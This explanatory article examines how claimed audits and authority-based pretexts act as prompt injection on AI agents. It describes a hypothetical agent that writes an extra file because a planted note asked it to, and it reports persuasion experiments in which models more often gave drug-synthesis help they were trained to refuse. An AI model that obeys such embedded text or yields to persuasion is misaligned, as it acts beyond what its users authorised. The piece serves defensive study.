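# Authoritative pretexts and AI agents: how claimed audits and orders get a model to act, and what limits the files it writes

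## Pretexts, prompt injection and agents that write files

A pretext is a false but plausible reason for a request. For example, a caller might get staff records from a payroll clerk by falsely claiming to need them for an audit. Pretexts can also work on language models. The consequences are greater with an agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it change files, send messages or run programs. Researchers study pretexts aimed at agents as a form of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model act against the instructions of its developer or user.

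Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the documents in a project folder. One of them is a short note from an unnamed colleague, saying that an audit requires a record of each summary in a second folder, which the user never mentioned. The agent writes the summary and saves a copy in the second folder. This does no visible harm, and the audit may be real, but the agent saved the copy only because of a note that anyone able to add a document to the project folder could have written.

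### From a sentence to a changed file

A language model only generates text, so other software has to turn that text into a file. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, describes the usual arrangement. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source: system (OpenAI), developer, user, assistant (the model) or tool. A system or developer message lists the available tools and the syntax for each. To use a tool, the model generates a tool call, which is a message addressed to the tool with argument values such as a file name. The surrounding software carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation as a message with the tool role, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

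In the folder case, the early calls read the documents and add the colleague's note to the model's context, the text from which it generates its next output. The context also contains the user's request. In the survey *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) map how attackers construct prompt injections and call the map PIAtlas. They trace the vulnerability to one design choice, that any text in the context can in principle influence the next action.

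The model then either writes a summary for the user or makes another tool call, this time to write a file, with a path and contents as its arguments. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on how agents disclose information through their tool calls, lists what an injected instruction can affect at this stage: which tool the model selects, the argument values it supplies, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. Here the colleague's sentence has led the model to select a write operation the task did not need and a path the user did not choose.

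Safeguards can interrupt this sequence at several points. The earliest is reading, since an agent can't follow instructions in a document it can't access. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to give an agent only the data it needs for the task. Next, the model's maker can train it to treat the note only as information about the folder.

The software can still block a write call after the model has generated it. Permission scoping uses software to limit which tools, folders and argument values an agent may use, whatever the model decides. If the agent may write only inside the project folder, a call to write anywhere else fails, however convincing the claimed audit was. A confirmation step, in which a person or a separate checker must approve a proposed action, acts at the same point but depends on judgement, and the claimed audit may persuade the approver just as it persuaded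 the model. Once the file exists, the only remedy is to find and undo the change, which is harder if another program has already acted on it.

OpenAI allowed for both of these late limits in the October 2025 Spec. It proposed a structured record of what the user has authorised, with fields for the allowed tools, constraints on them, a maximum cost and a time limit, so that the platform could enforce the terms. It also warned that if the scope were so narrow that users had to give constant approvals, they could learn to confirm everything automatically.

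These limits address what computer security calls the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program to misuse its legitimate powers, which that person lacks. The colleague may have no right to write in the second folder, but the agent does, so the colleague only needs to persuade the agent.

### Injection and jailbreak

Damianakis and Psounis formally define the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the standing instructions of whoever deployed the model), u is the user's message, and d is everything else the model takes in, such as documents, emails, web pages and tool results. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as data. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts the hostile text in u, for example by telling a company's assistant that a manager has waived one of the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, such as the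 note in the folder, a third party plants the text in d and waits for the model to read it.

In this definition, the attacker looks for the text most likely to produce a response that meets the attacker's objective while breaking the rules in s or departing from what the user wanted. Models generate text partly at random, so the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next. Experimenters therefore repeat the test and report an attack success rate, which for agents is the share of trials in which the model attempts the action the attacker wanted.

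In its advice to users, OpenAI defines prompt injection more narrowly, as an attack that always comes from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. It describes the attack as social engineering and compares it to phishing. The comparison fits pretexts well but fits other injections less well, since some work by imitating a file format or hiding text in a code and involve little persuasion.

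People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, which Willison (2024) was already complaining about in March of that year. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to extract content that its makers trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis point out that this defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, whereas an injection is defined by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or a user with the attacker's text. The categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids it. If someone talks a model with no system prompt into giving forbidden instructions, there is no application to subvert, so that is only a jailbreak.

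Saving a copy of a summary is an ordinary, lawful action that agents that write files perform all day. When the request to do so comes from a pretext in a document, the only thing wrong with it is its source, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives it no particular reason to refuse this one. A model's strong record against jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence that it will resist such a pretext.

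### Who outranks whom

Model makers try to settle these conflicts in advance with an instruction hierarchy, an intended ranking of the sources a model reads. Damianakis and Psounis condensed several vendors' documents into roughly the following tiers of authority.

| Authority | Sources |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The system prompt of the platform or provider |
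| High | The developer's instructions and formal tool definitions |
| Medium | The end user's messages and customised settings |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's own earlier messages and working notes |
| None | Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from sub-agents, automatically extracted memories, text quoted inside a user's message |

By default, lower-level text must not override a higher-level instruction, however authoritative the wording. An order from the chief executive that reaches the model inside a document has only the document's authority. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, commands, moral appeals and clever reasoning from a lower level also should not change how the model interprets higher levels.

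The table is a summary of intended behaviour, and no vendor has adopted it as a standard. OpenAI reorganised its Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version includes an updated "chain of command", the company's name for its ranking, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Experiments are needed to show how far models follow the ranking.

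The bottom tier has an exception that is important for pretexts. A user can delegate authority to a document, sometimes implicitly. A programmer who asks a coding agent for a new feature normally expects it to follow the project's AGENTS.md, an instruction file that such agents read at startup and treat as standing orders. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI wanted the model to judge by circumstances. An AGENTS.md in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. The model should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those the user clearly intended that carry little risk, and ask when an instruction might be genuine but could have serious side effects. Otherwise it should make its best guess and flag the assumption prominently.

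The colleague's note is hard to judge by these tests because it sits in the folder the user pointed to, it concerns the summary, and the extra copy looks low-risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends the assistant to an internal wiki for new security procedures, but an attacker has altered the page to include directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask, and the model can recognize the attack because the directions contradict ordinary security practice. A request to keep a record for an audit has no such contradiction. These requests are routine in offices, so a model would be a poor assistant if it ignored them all, but anyone who could write a plausible sentence could direct a model that always complied.

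### A reason to comply

Damianakis and Psounis derived six classes of attack by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text an attacker could change. Instruction manipulation alters the instruction itself, for instance by cancelling earlier ones. Structural spoofing changes the apparent source of the text, and obfuscation makes the text harder for filters to read, for instance by encoding it. Social engineering supplies a reason to comply, scenario framing changes the world or role in which the model is to act, and output coercion constrains the form of the response, for instance by forbidding a refusal. Most attacks combine classes. Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a heuristic, though none of the 1,488 categories they collected from 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class.

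A pretext is one of seven social engineering techniques. It gives a purpose for the request, such as research, security testing or preventing harm. One named type of pretext is a claimed operational need, which includes compliance and record keeping. An authority claim, by contrast, is about who is asking or who has approved. The writer poses as an administrator or as the user, announces an official policy, or says that someone has already consented. The other five techniques are emotional appeals, urgency and threats, commitment (building on a small earlier agreement), social proof, and appeals to argument or duty.

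Small changes of wording can move a sentence from one technique to another, even when the resulting file is the same. If the colleague cites a company policy, that is an authority claim. If the colleague mentions a need for complete records, it is a pretext, and if the colleague says everyone on the team saves a copy, it is social proof. An experiment that measures the effect of authority does not necessarily measure the effect of a pretext, even if a real attacker would use both together. "Framing" in its general sense covers any wording around a request that changes how the writer presents it but not what the writer asks for. The survey's "scenario framing" is narrower and covers only personas, simulations, fictions and games.

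A more important distinction is between claiming authority and faking it. Chat systems use labels and special markers to show the model where a developer's instruction ends and a web page begins. An attacker can imitate those markers in a document or fabricate a tool result. Damianakis and Psounis call it structural spoofing when an attacker shows authority through tags, formats or fake tool output, and social engineering when the attacker makes the same claim in prose.

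Developers can counter forged formatting mechanically. In OpenAI's design, the application sets the role of every message, not the model, and OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in marked blocks or structured data formats. These measures help little against the colleague's note, because it contains no forged formatting. It is ordinary English that the software has correctly labelled as tool output. To resist it, either the model must follow the ranking despite the reason it has read, or something outside the conversation must check whether the audit exists. The survey lists both training to resist persuasion and verifying authority outside the prompt as remedies.

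Attackers do use these techniques. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and the first author checked a sample of the labels. They found social engineering in 29% of the templates. The share was 67% in a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Two widely used agent benchmarks, ASB and InjecAgent, contained none, so a defence can score well on both without being tested against a claimed audit.

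These are counts of what people wrote, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other contest achieved their aim. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long texts, offers a more direct hint that claiming authority can help. Its "authority spoofing" attack, which poses as a trusted body, such as conference organisers addressing a model that reviews papers, outperformed the existing hand-written attacks that rely on syntax.

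A hint of that kind leaves three questions open. The first is whether framing changes what a model does when the request stays the same, which requires comparing the same request with and without the claimed reason. The second is why behaviour changes, if it does. Damianakis and Psounis point to susceptibility to social pressure, which models inherit from human writing, and to the helpfulness that later training reinforces. A more mundane possibility is that models are guessing, often correctly, that a note about record keeping reflects what the user wants. The third is which safeguards still work when the model is fooled. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot, in any practical sense, solve it. OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both taken this position publicly since late 2025. If that is right, some pretexts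 will succeed, and the damage will depend on what the software lets a persuaded model write.

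## How pretexts work on people: a hospital experiment and a phishing-training trial

Researchers have studied for decades how people are deceived by pretexts. Their findings show what makes a false request work in places where staff carry out routine instructions all day, and that training those staff to be suspicious helps little. We can't infer from these findings how a model will respond.

### The doctor on the telephone

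In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on nurses who did not know they were taking part. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* gives a detailed account. A member of the team telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to take a drug called Astroten from the medicine cabinet and give 20 mg to a patient, Mr Jones. The maximum daily dose on the label was 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived, in about ten minutes.

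Astroten was a sugar pill that the team had invented. A hidden observer on the ward ended the trial when the nurse approached the patient with the medicine, began to contact another professional, or reached a ten-minute limit.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, although they had four grounds for refusing. Hospital rules did not allow medication on a telephone order, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, the dose was twice the printed maximum, and the nurse could not confirm that the caller was a doctor. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

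The team also described the situation to 33 nurses and nursing students at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. These were different people, mostly students, with no impatient doctor on the phone, so the size of the gap between their answers and what nurses did in the experiment means little. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt staff who say they would never fall for such a call.

Interviews soon after each call showed that about half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A clearer label might have helped the nurses who missed the limit, but not those who read it and deferred to the caller. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. The rule against telephone orders was therefore broken too routinely for Dr Smith's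 call to serve as a warning.

The call relied mostly on a claim of authority, with some urgency. Dr Smith gave no reason for the dose, and his excuse for the missing signature was the closest he came to a pretext. Every nurse heard the same script, so the experiment cannot show which part of it mattered.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another overdose order, and only two prepared to give it, compared with 21 of 22 in the earlier experiment. Chance can't plausibly explain the drop, but Rank and Jacobson had changed three things at once. The caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they were free to consult colleagues. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, attributes the drop to the chance to talk to others, but the study's design can't establish that. The familiar name is the least likely explanation,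 since it should have made the caller more believable. The other two are more likely, since either would give a nurse a reason to question the order.

Clinicians can still follow a wrong order when colleagues are nearby. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues ran a simulated emergency with 48 paediatric resuscitation teams, in which an actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect drug order. Half the teams followed it. Simply Psychology rates this as the most trustworthy evidence on whether clinicians follow a wrong order from a superior, although it comes from a simulation.

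Nurses' sense of responsibility may also affect whether they obey. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *WHEN NURSES OBEY OR DEFY INAPPROPRIATE PHYSICIAN ORDERS*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses about orders they had thought potentially harmful. According to JoVE, the nurses who had refused felt more personally responsible than those who had complied. Dr Smith's promise to sign the form may have weakened that feeling in Hofling's nurses by making the dose his decision, but Hofling's team never asked them about it.

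### A reason with nothing in it

A pretext supplies a reason, and Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested how much the content of a reason matters in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. At a library photocopier in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. One group heard only the request. A second group also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. A third group heard that the experimenter needed the machine "because I have to make copies", which has the form of a reason but adds no information.

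The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and large if that person had fewer.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 people agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but it didn't help with a large favour, where only the real reason seemed to work. Langer and colleagues explained this with the idea of a script, a habitual sequence that people follow without attending to the details. The script here is roughly that people agree to a favour when they are given a reason, and they follow it until agreeing would take some effort, when they start to consider what the reason says.

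The evidence for this explanation is thin. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman combined the results for small and large favours and found that agreement was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the real reason did better over the whole sample. The striking result is that the empty reason raised agreement to small favours by 33 percentage points, but this is based on about 15 people in each group and has a standard error of 14 points. The evidence that the empty reason works for small favours but not large ones is weaker still, because the difference between the two effects is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

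*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) partially replicated the photocopier experiment with new wordings and found, contrary to the theory, that people did attend to content. They were less willing to give way to someone who did not want to wait than to someone who felt really sick. Two further studies at copiers also failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one in popular books that "because" is a magic word.

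Another experiment in the 1978 paper is less famous but closer to office pretexts. Langer and colleagues first collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 university secretaries to see what ordinary memos looked like. About two thirds were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo containing only an instruction to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. When the memo was an unsigned request, the usual format, 90% of the secretaries returned it. Across three less usual formats, which were signed or worded as demands, 60% did.

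With only ten secretaries per format, the advantage of the familiar format is uncertain. The overall result is more certain, since 27 of the 40 secretaries followed an instruction that had no purpose they could have identified. Langer and colleagues took this as evidence of mindlessness. The secretaries might instead have reasoned that much office paperwork has a purpose clear only to someone else, and that returning a sheet of paper takes less effort than finding out why. That would be a sensible policy, but an attacker could exploit it as well as a thoughtless habit. Either way, small requests are the most likely to escape scrutiny, and saving one more copy of a summary is a very small request.

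### Why an audit notice fits an office

Phishing uses deceptive messages, usually emails, to get people to click a harmful link, open an attachment or reveal a password. It relies on the same means of persuasion as Dr Smith's call, including authority, which is one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence. Researchers have since tried those principles on language models.

Some phishing emails are much harder to spot than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to rate this difficulty, so that organisations could take it into account when they test their staff. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the method in two parts.

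The first is a count of cues, the features of an email that might give it away or tempt the reader to click. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, disguised links, time pressure, imitation of a business process, and posing as a colleague or authority figure. Up to 8 cues count as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. An email with fewer cues is harder to detect.

The second part, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. The rater gives each of five elements an even-numbered score from 0 to 8, adds the first four and subtracts the fifth, which covers training and warnings the recipients have had. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

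Suppose an email says that auditors need copies of recent payment approvals. The scores below are invented, but they follow the guide's criteria. One column is for a finance team near the end of its financial year, and the other is for hospital ward staff at a quiet time.

| Element | Finance team | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a real workplace process | 8 | 2 |
| Is relevant to the recipients' work | 8 | 2 |
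| Fits current events | 6 | 0 |
| Raises worry about ignoring it | 6 | 4 |
| Recipients' training and warnings (subtracted) | 4 | 4 |
| Premise alignment | 24, strong | 4, weak |

If the email has few cues, the scale rates it very difficult for the finance team to detect and moderately difficult for the ward. Raising the finance team's training score to the maximum of 8 would lower the total only to 20, which is still strong. Both groups get the same wording, so a filter that checked only the text would miss most of the difference.

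Audits also suit this kind of deception because real auditors do things that would normally look suspicious coming from a stranger. They come from outside the usual chain of command, ask for copies of internal records, set deadlines, and may have good reason not to explain why they picked a particular record. A claimed audit therefore explains most of what might look odd about the request, and an employee who resists risks obstructing a legitimate check.

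### Eight months of simulated phishing

Organisations usually respond to phishing by training people. Many send employees simulated phishing emails and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report one of the largest controlled tests of this approach. It covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, who received one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023.

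The health system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, anyone who clicked saw a training page that was either static or interactive, and either generic or adapted to the email they had fallen for. Ten different emails rotated through the groups in different orders, so that a run of easy-to-spot emails would not be mistaken for an effect of training.

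On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The yearly security course, mandatory for all employees, showed no measurable benefit. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date.

The choice of email mattered far more. Two warnings about compromised accounts or passwords each caught under 2% of recipients, while a notice about a new dress code caught 27.7% and one about vacation and sick-leave policy caught 30.8%. On the vacation notice, the control group's rate was 31.0% and the trained groups ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%, so training made essentially no difference to how many people fell for the most effective lure. The Phish Scale allows a deduction of up to 8 points for training, but on this evidence the deduction for that email should have been close to zero.

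The trial only partly supports the idea that dull administrative notices work best because they fit the workplace. A notice about enrolling for staff benefits also appeared to come from human resources, but it fooled just 7.6% of recipients. The emails differed in many ways at once, and none was an audit notice.

One problem was that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing link than those who saw one and left early. Perhaps interactive training works when people do it, or perhaps conscientious people both finish their training and avoid suspicious links. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who finished the static pages showed no such advantage, but they leave the question open.

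The trial also shows how risk builds up over time. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had resisted all seven earlier emails. An attacker who needs to fool only one person can keep sending new stories.

These results come from one health system, and clicking a phishing link is less serious than handing over a password. The control group's error page may also have taught some people to be wary, which would make training look less useful than it is. But an earlier randomised study by Lain and colleagues, of 14,000 employees at another organisation, found no benefit from such training and some sign of harm. Most results that favour training come from workplace studies without a true control group, or from laboratory volunteers, who spend minutes on material that employees close in seconds.

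### Safeguards that work on people who believe the story

Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money may do better to spend it on technical measures, such as a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website. If an email fools an employee into opening a convincing fake site, the password manager leaves the password field empty because the web address doesn't match the stored one.

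That protects passwords, but a pretext that asks someone to send a file or pay an invoice involves no false web address, so organisations rely on procedures instead.

One defence is for an employee who receives a sensitive request to hang up, or leave the email unanswered, and call the supposed sender on a number from the organisation's own directory. A number given in the message may lead straight back to the attacker. The FBI recommends checking sensitive requests through a second channel, as Boots (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, a study of AI agents that deceive one another. Boots also separates three things that such a message can blur together: who the sender is, whether the evidence supports the sender's claims, and whether anyone has permitted the action. A call to the psychiatry department would have exposed Dr Smith as an impostor. If he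 had been a real doctor, the call would have confirmed his identity, but the dose would still have been twice the limit.

Large payments commonly require two approvers, but the value of this rule depends on the second approver having an independent way to judge the request. A pharmacist who checks a prescription against the patient's record can catch an overdose that a nurse has accepted. A second manager who sees only the same forged audit notice has nothing to check it against. The resuscitation teams that followed a wrong order did so with several trained people in the room. Hospitals also use read-back rules, under which a nurse repeats a spoken order to the person who gave it. This catches a misheard dose but not an impostor, who would confirm the false order.

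Both procedures depend on someone insisting on them, a weakness Hofling's nurses would have recognised. Calling back delays an impatient superior and implies that the person might be lying. If most urgent requests are genuine, staff learn that checking only causes irritation, and they stop doing it, just as the ban on telephone orders lapsed.

Least privilege, the computer security practice of limiting each employee's powers to what the job requires, avoids that confrontation. If a clerk's account cannot export the whole staff database, the system blocks the attempt and the clerk doesn't have to challenge a superior. Permission scoping applies the same idea to agents, and it works whether or not an agent resembles a deceived employee. But these limits don't prevent misuse of the access a job does require. A payroll clerk needs access to payroll records, so a caller with a convincing story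 about an audit could still get them from the clerk.

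## The persuasion experiment: 126,000 conversations with three models

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, May 2026) tested whether tactics that persuade people also make language models grant requests that their makers trained them to refuse. Hofling's team could telephone each nurse only once, but these researchers put the same request to a model hundreds of times in fresh conversations, then changed a few words and repeated the whole series.

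### Cialdini's principles

The tactics come from Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the paper. In Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, he describes seven shortcuts people use when they have too much information to weigh. People tend to defer to experts and officials (authority), act in line with what they have already agreed to (commitment), help those they like (liking), return favours (reciprocity), want what is running out (scarcity), do what others do (social proof) and favour members of their own group (unity).

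The list has no entry for a pretext, and Meincke and colleagues did not test one.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) had already used persuasion against models in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They drew up a list of persuasion techniques from decades of social science and automatically rewrote forbidden requests to use them. They reported a success rate of over 92% within ten trials on Llama-2-7b-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With ten trials, an independent 22% chance of success per attempt would be enough for about 92% of requests to get through at least once. Meincke and colleagues counted every conversation separately, which by itself makes their percentages look lower.

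### One request in two wordings

For each principle, Meincke and colleagues wrote two prompts asking for help making a regulated substance. One used the principle, and the control left it out but had a similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, a famous scientist asked the question in one version and a stranger in the other. Any consistent difference in the replies must come from the words that changed.

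The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are their makers' small models, and all three are reasoning models, which generate text working through a request before they answer it.

The team took candidate substances from the US federal drug schedules and an official list of regulated chemicals, and sorted them by pharmacological category. They tried every candidate on the models and kept those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. From these they drew one target per category: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor (a chemical used to make drugs). They ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version 500 times, which gives 3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000 conversations.

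Another language model graded the replies for compliance on three levels. Refusals counted as no compliance, replies that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities as partial compliance, and replies that gave a specific method as full compliance. The scale measures how specific a reply is, so a reply could count as full compliance even if its method was wrong.

Two people checked the grading, and their scores correlated with the model's at about 0.73, where 1 is the maximum. They read a random sample of 70 conversations, according to Dolan (2026) in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*. With so few conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. A correlation also can't show whether the model graded too leniently throughout. Consistent leniency would inflate the compliance rates for both versions of a prompt, so the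 difference between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

### What changed, and by how much

Overall, the models complied in 35.3% of conversations with the control prompts and 51.3% of those with the persuasive ones. Dolan describes this as complying "in some capacity", so the figures appear to include partial answers.

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Rise in percentage points |
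|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

The experiment tested seven persuasion principles on each of three models, making 21 pairs. Compliance rose in all 21, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. If persuasion had no effect and compliance in each pair were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of 21 rises would be about one in two million, so framing clearly changed what these models wrote.

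The effect varies a lot around that average, though. Commitment alone accounts for a third of the overall rise, and the other six principles average 12 points. The rise can be much larger in single cases. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request went from 6% to 66% when the request came from a relative instead of a stranger.

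In the control column, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, even though every row used the same models, substances and underlying request, and no control used the principle under test. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than the effect of the strongest principle, so apparently incidental choices of wording and format mattered as much as persuasion did.

In the example that Meincke and colleagues give for commitment, the control is the question alone, and models complied with it 47% of the time. When the famous scientist asked in a short imagined scene, models complied only 35% of the time, so an attacker would have done better to ask without the scene. The scene may have made the models more cautious, and the famous name may have offset part of that effect. The 10-point rise is a real effect of who asks within that scene, but it does not show that adding an authority claim to a plain request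 makes compliance more likely.

This is one reason to heed the team's warning against ranking the principles. They wrote one pair of prompts per principle. Running each version 9,000 times gives a precise estimate for that pair but little evidence about other ways of claiming authority, so the effective sample for this purpose is seven pairs of prompts.

The seven pairs were also not typical examples of persuasion. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that simple tactics often failed on newer models, so the team had to use subtler ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) describes the study as preregistered, meaning that the team recorded their plan before collecting the data. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing a flattering analysis afterwards, but it doesn't make the prompts representative. The results establish that at least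 one wording of each principle works on these models. This is reason for developers to worry, but it isn't enough to predict how well an arbitrary persuasive message will work.

### Why the pilot found a bigger effect

An earlier study by largely the same team, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), reported a much larger rise in compliance. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a local anaesthetic. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. In the authority prompts, the user claimed that either a famous AI developer or someone who knew nothing about AI had promised that the model would help. Naming the developer instead of the other person raised compliance from 32% to 72% for the insult and from 5% to 95% for the drug.

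The effect fell from 39 points in the pilot to 16 in the main experiment. The team attributes the drop to the pilot's smaller, non-reasoning model and to the insult being an easier request. But they also rewrote the prompts, replaced a yes-or-no score with three levels, and chose the targets differently, and any of these could have changed the size of the effect. The similar starting points, 33% and 35%, don't rule this out, because they also depend on the prompts and targets. The drop is therefore not a reliable measure of how much better models have become at resisting persuasion.

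Persuasion had a smaller effect in the pilot's follow-up tests. When the team added three more insults and two more drugs on the same model, in a pool of 70,000 conversations, the effect shrank to 28 percentage points. They then tested all seven requests with each of the seven persuasion principles on GPT-4o, a larger model that also lacks a reasoning step. Of the 49 combinations, the team excluded 12 in which GPT-4o always complied without persuasion and 10 in which it never complied with or without it. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

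GPT-4o's average rise across all 49 combinations can't have been more than about 6 points, compared with 16 points for the 2026 reasoning models. The team chose the targets for the 2026 models to leave room for movement. Newer models may well be harder to persuade, but we can't tell from these two studies by how much. We also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because it was switched on throughout the 2026 study.

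The pilot's controls varied even more than those in the later study. GPT-4o mini answered the bare drug question 0.7% of the time, but 99.9% of the time in the liking control, which surrounded the question with small talk but did not flatter the model. In the pilot, unlike in 2026, the authority prompt got the model to answer far more often than the bare question did. The effect of an authority claim evidently depends on the model and on the rest of the message, so a test of one wording can easily overstate or understate it.

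### When a model notices

The reasoning models sometimes recognised the tactic being used on them. In the liking condition, one reasoning trace included the line "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance plummets when a model detects a tactic, which they compared to people rebelling against a sales pitch. They gave no figures for how often this happened. If they are right, an attacker who makes a clumsy claim of authority could get less compliance than one who makes no such claim.

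A persuasion technique can also fail without any sign that the model noticed it. Jordan tested another of Cialdini's techniques, door-in-the-face, in which a person makes a large request, gets refused and then asks for something smaller. Jordan asked nine models for harsh one-line opinions about kinds of institution, such as which one deserved a particular accusation. On Claude Opus 5, a refused larger request raised compliance with the smaller one from 29% to 66%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same sequence lowered it from 25% to 2%. None of the 5,400 replies mentioned a persuasion tactic.

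Jordan's nine models included all three from the 2026 study. In that study, each of Cialdini's seven principles raised compliance on all three models, but in Jordan's, door-in-the-face lowered compliance by 16 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and produced no clear change on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. The difference could come from the technique or from the requests, since asking for an opinion about an institution is very different from asking for a drug recipe.

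Results on GPT-5 mini show how much such details can matter. In the commitment condition of the 2026 study, the model first answered a harmless question of the same kind, and the share of requests it did not refuse rose from 33% to 66%. Jordan also had the model answer a harmless question first, but a factual one about the kind of institution concerned, and compliance fell from 46% to 12%. Knowing only that a friendly exchange came before the request is therefore not enough to predict even the direction of the effect.

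### A famous scientist is not an auditor

The 2026 experiment is good evidence that the wording around a fixed request can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about the effect of a note that claims an audit. The scientist in the authority condition had prestige but no right to give the model orders, and mentioned no policy, approval or procedure. An audit notice may come from someone unknown and relies on an institution's authority. The experiment does not show whether a model would comply more often with a request backed by an institution than with one backed by a celebrity.

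Another difference is that Meincke and colleagues put every prompt in the user's message, whereas the model reads the note in the project folder as tool output. If training on the instruction hierarchy works, the same sentence should influence the model less in tool output than in a user's message.

A pretext probably has a larger effect on a request to save a summary than on a request for a drug recipe, because safety training works against the recipe but not the summary. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and models answered 263 of them on every try. A pretext for a harmless-looking file may therefore meet very little resistance to begin with.

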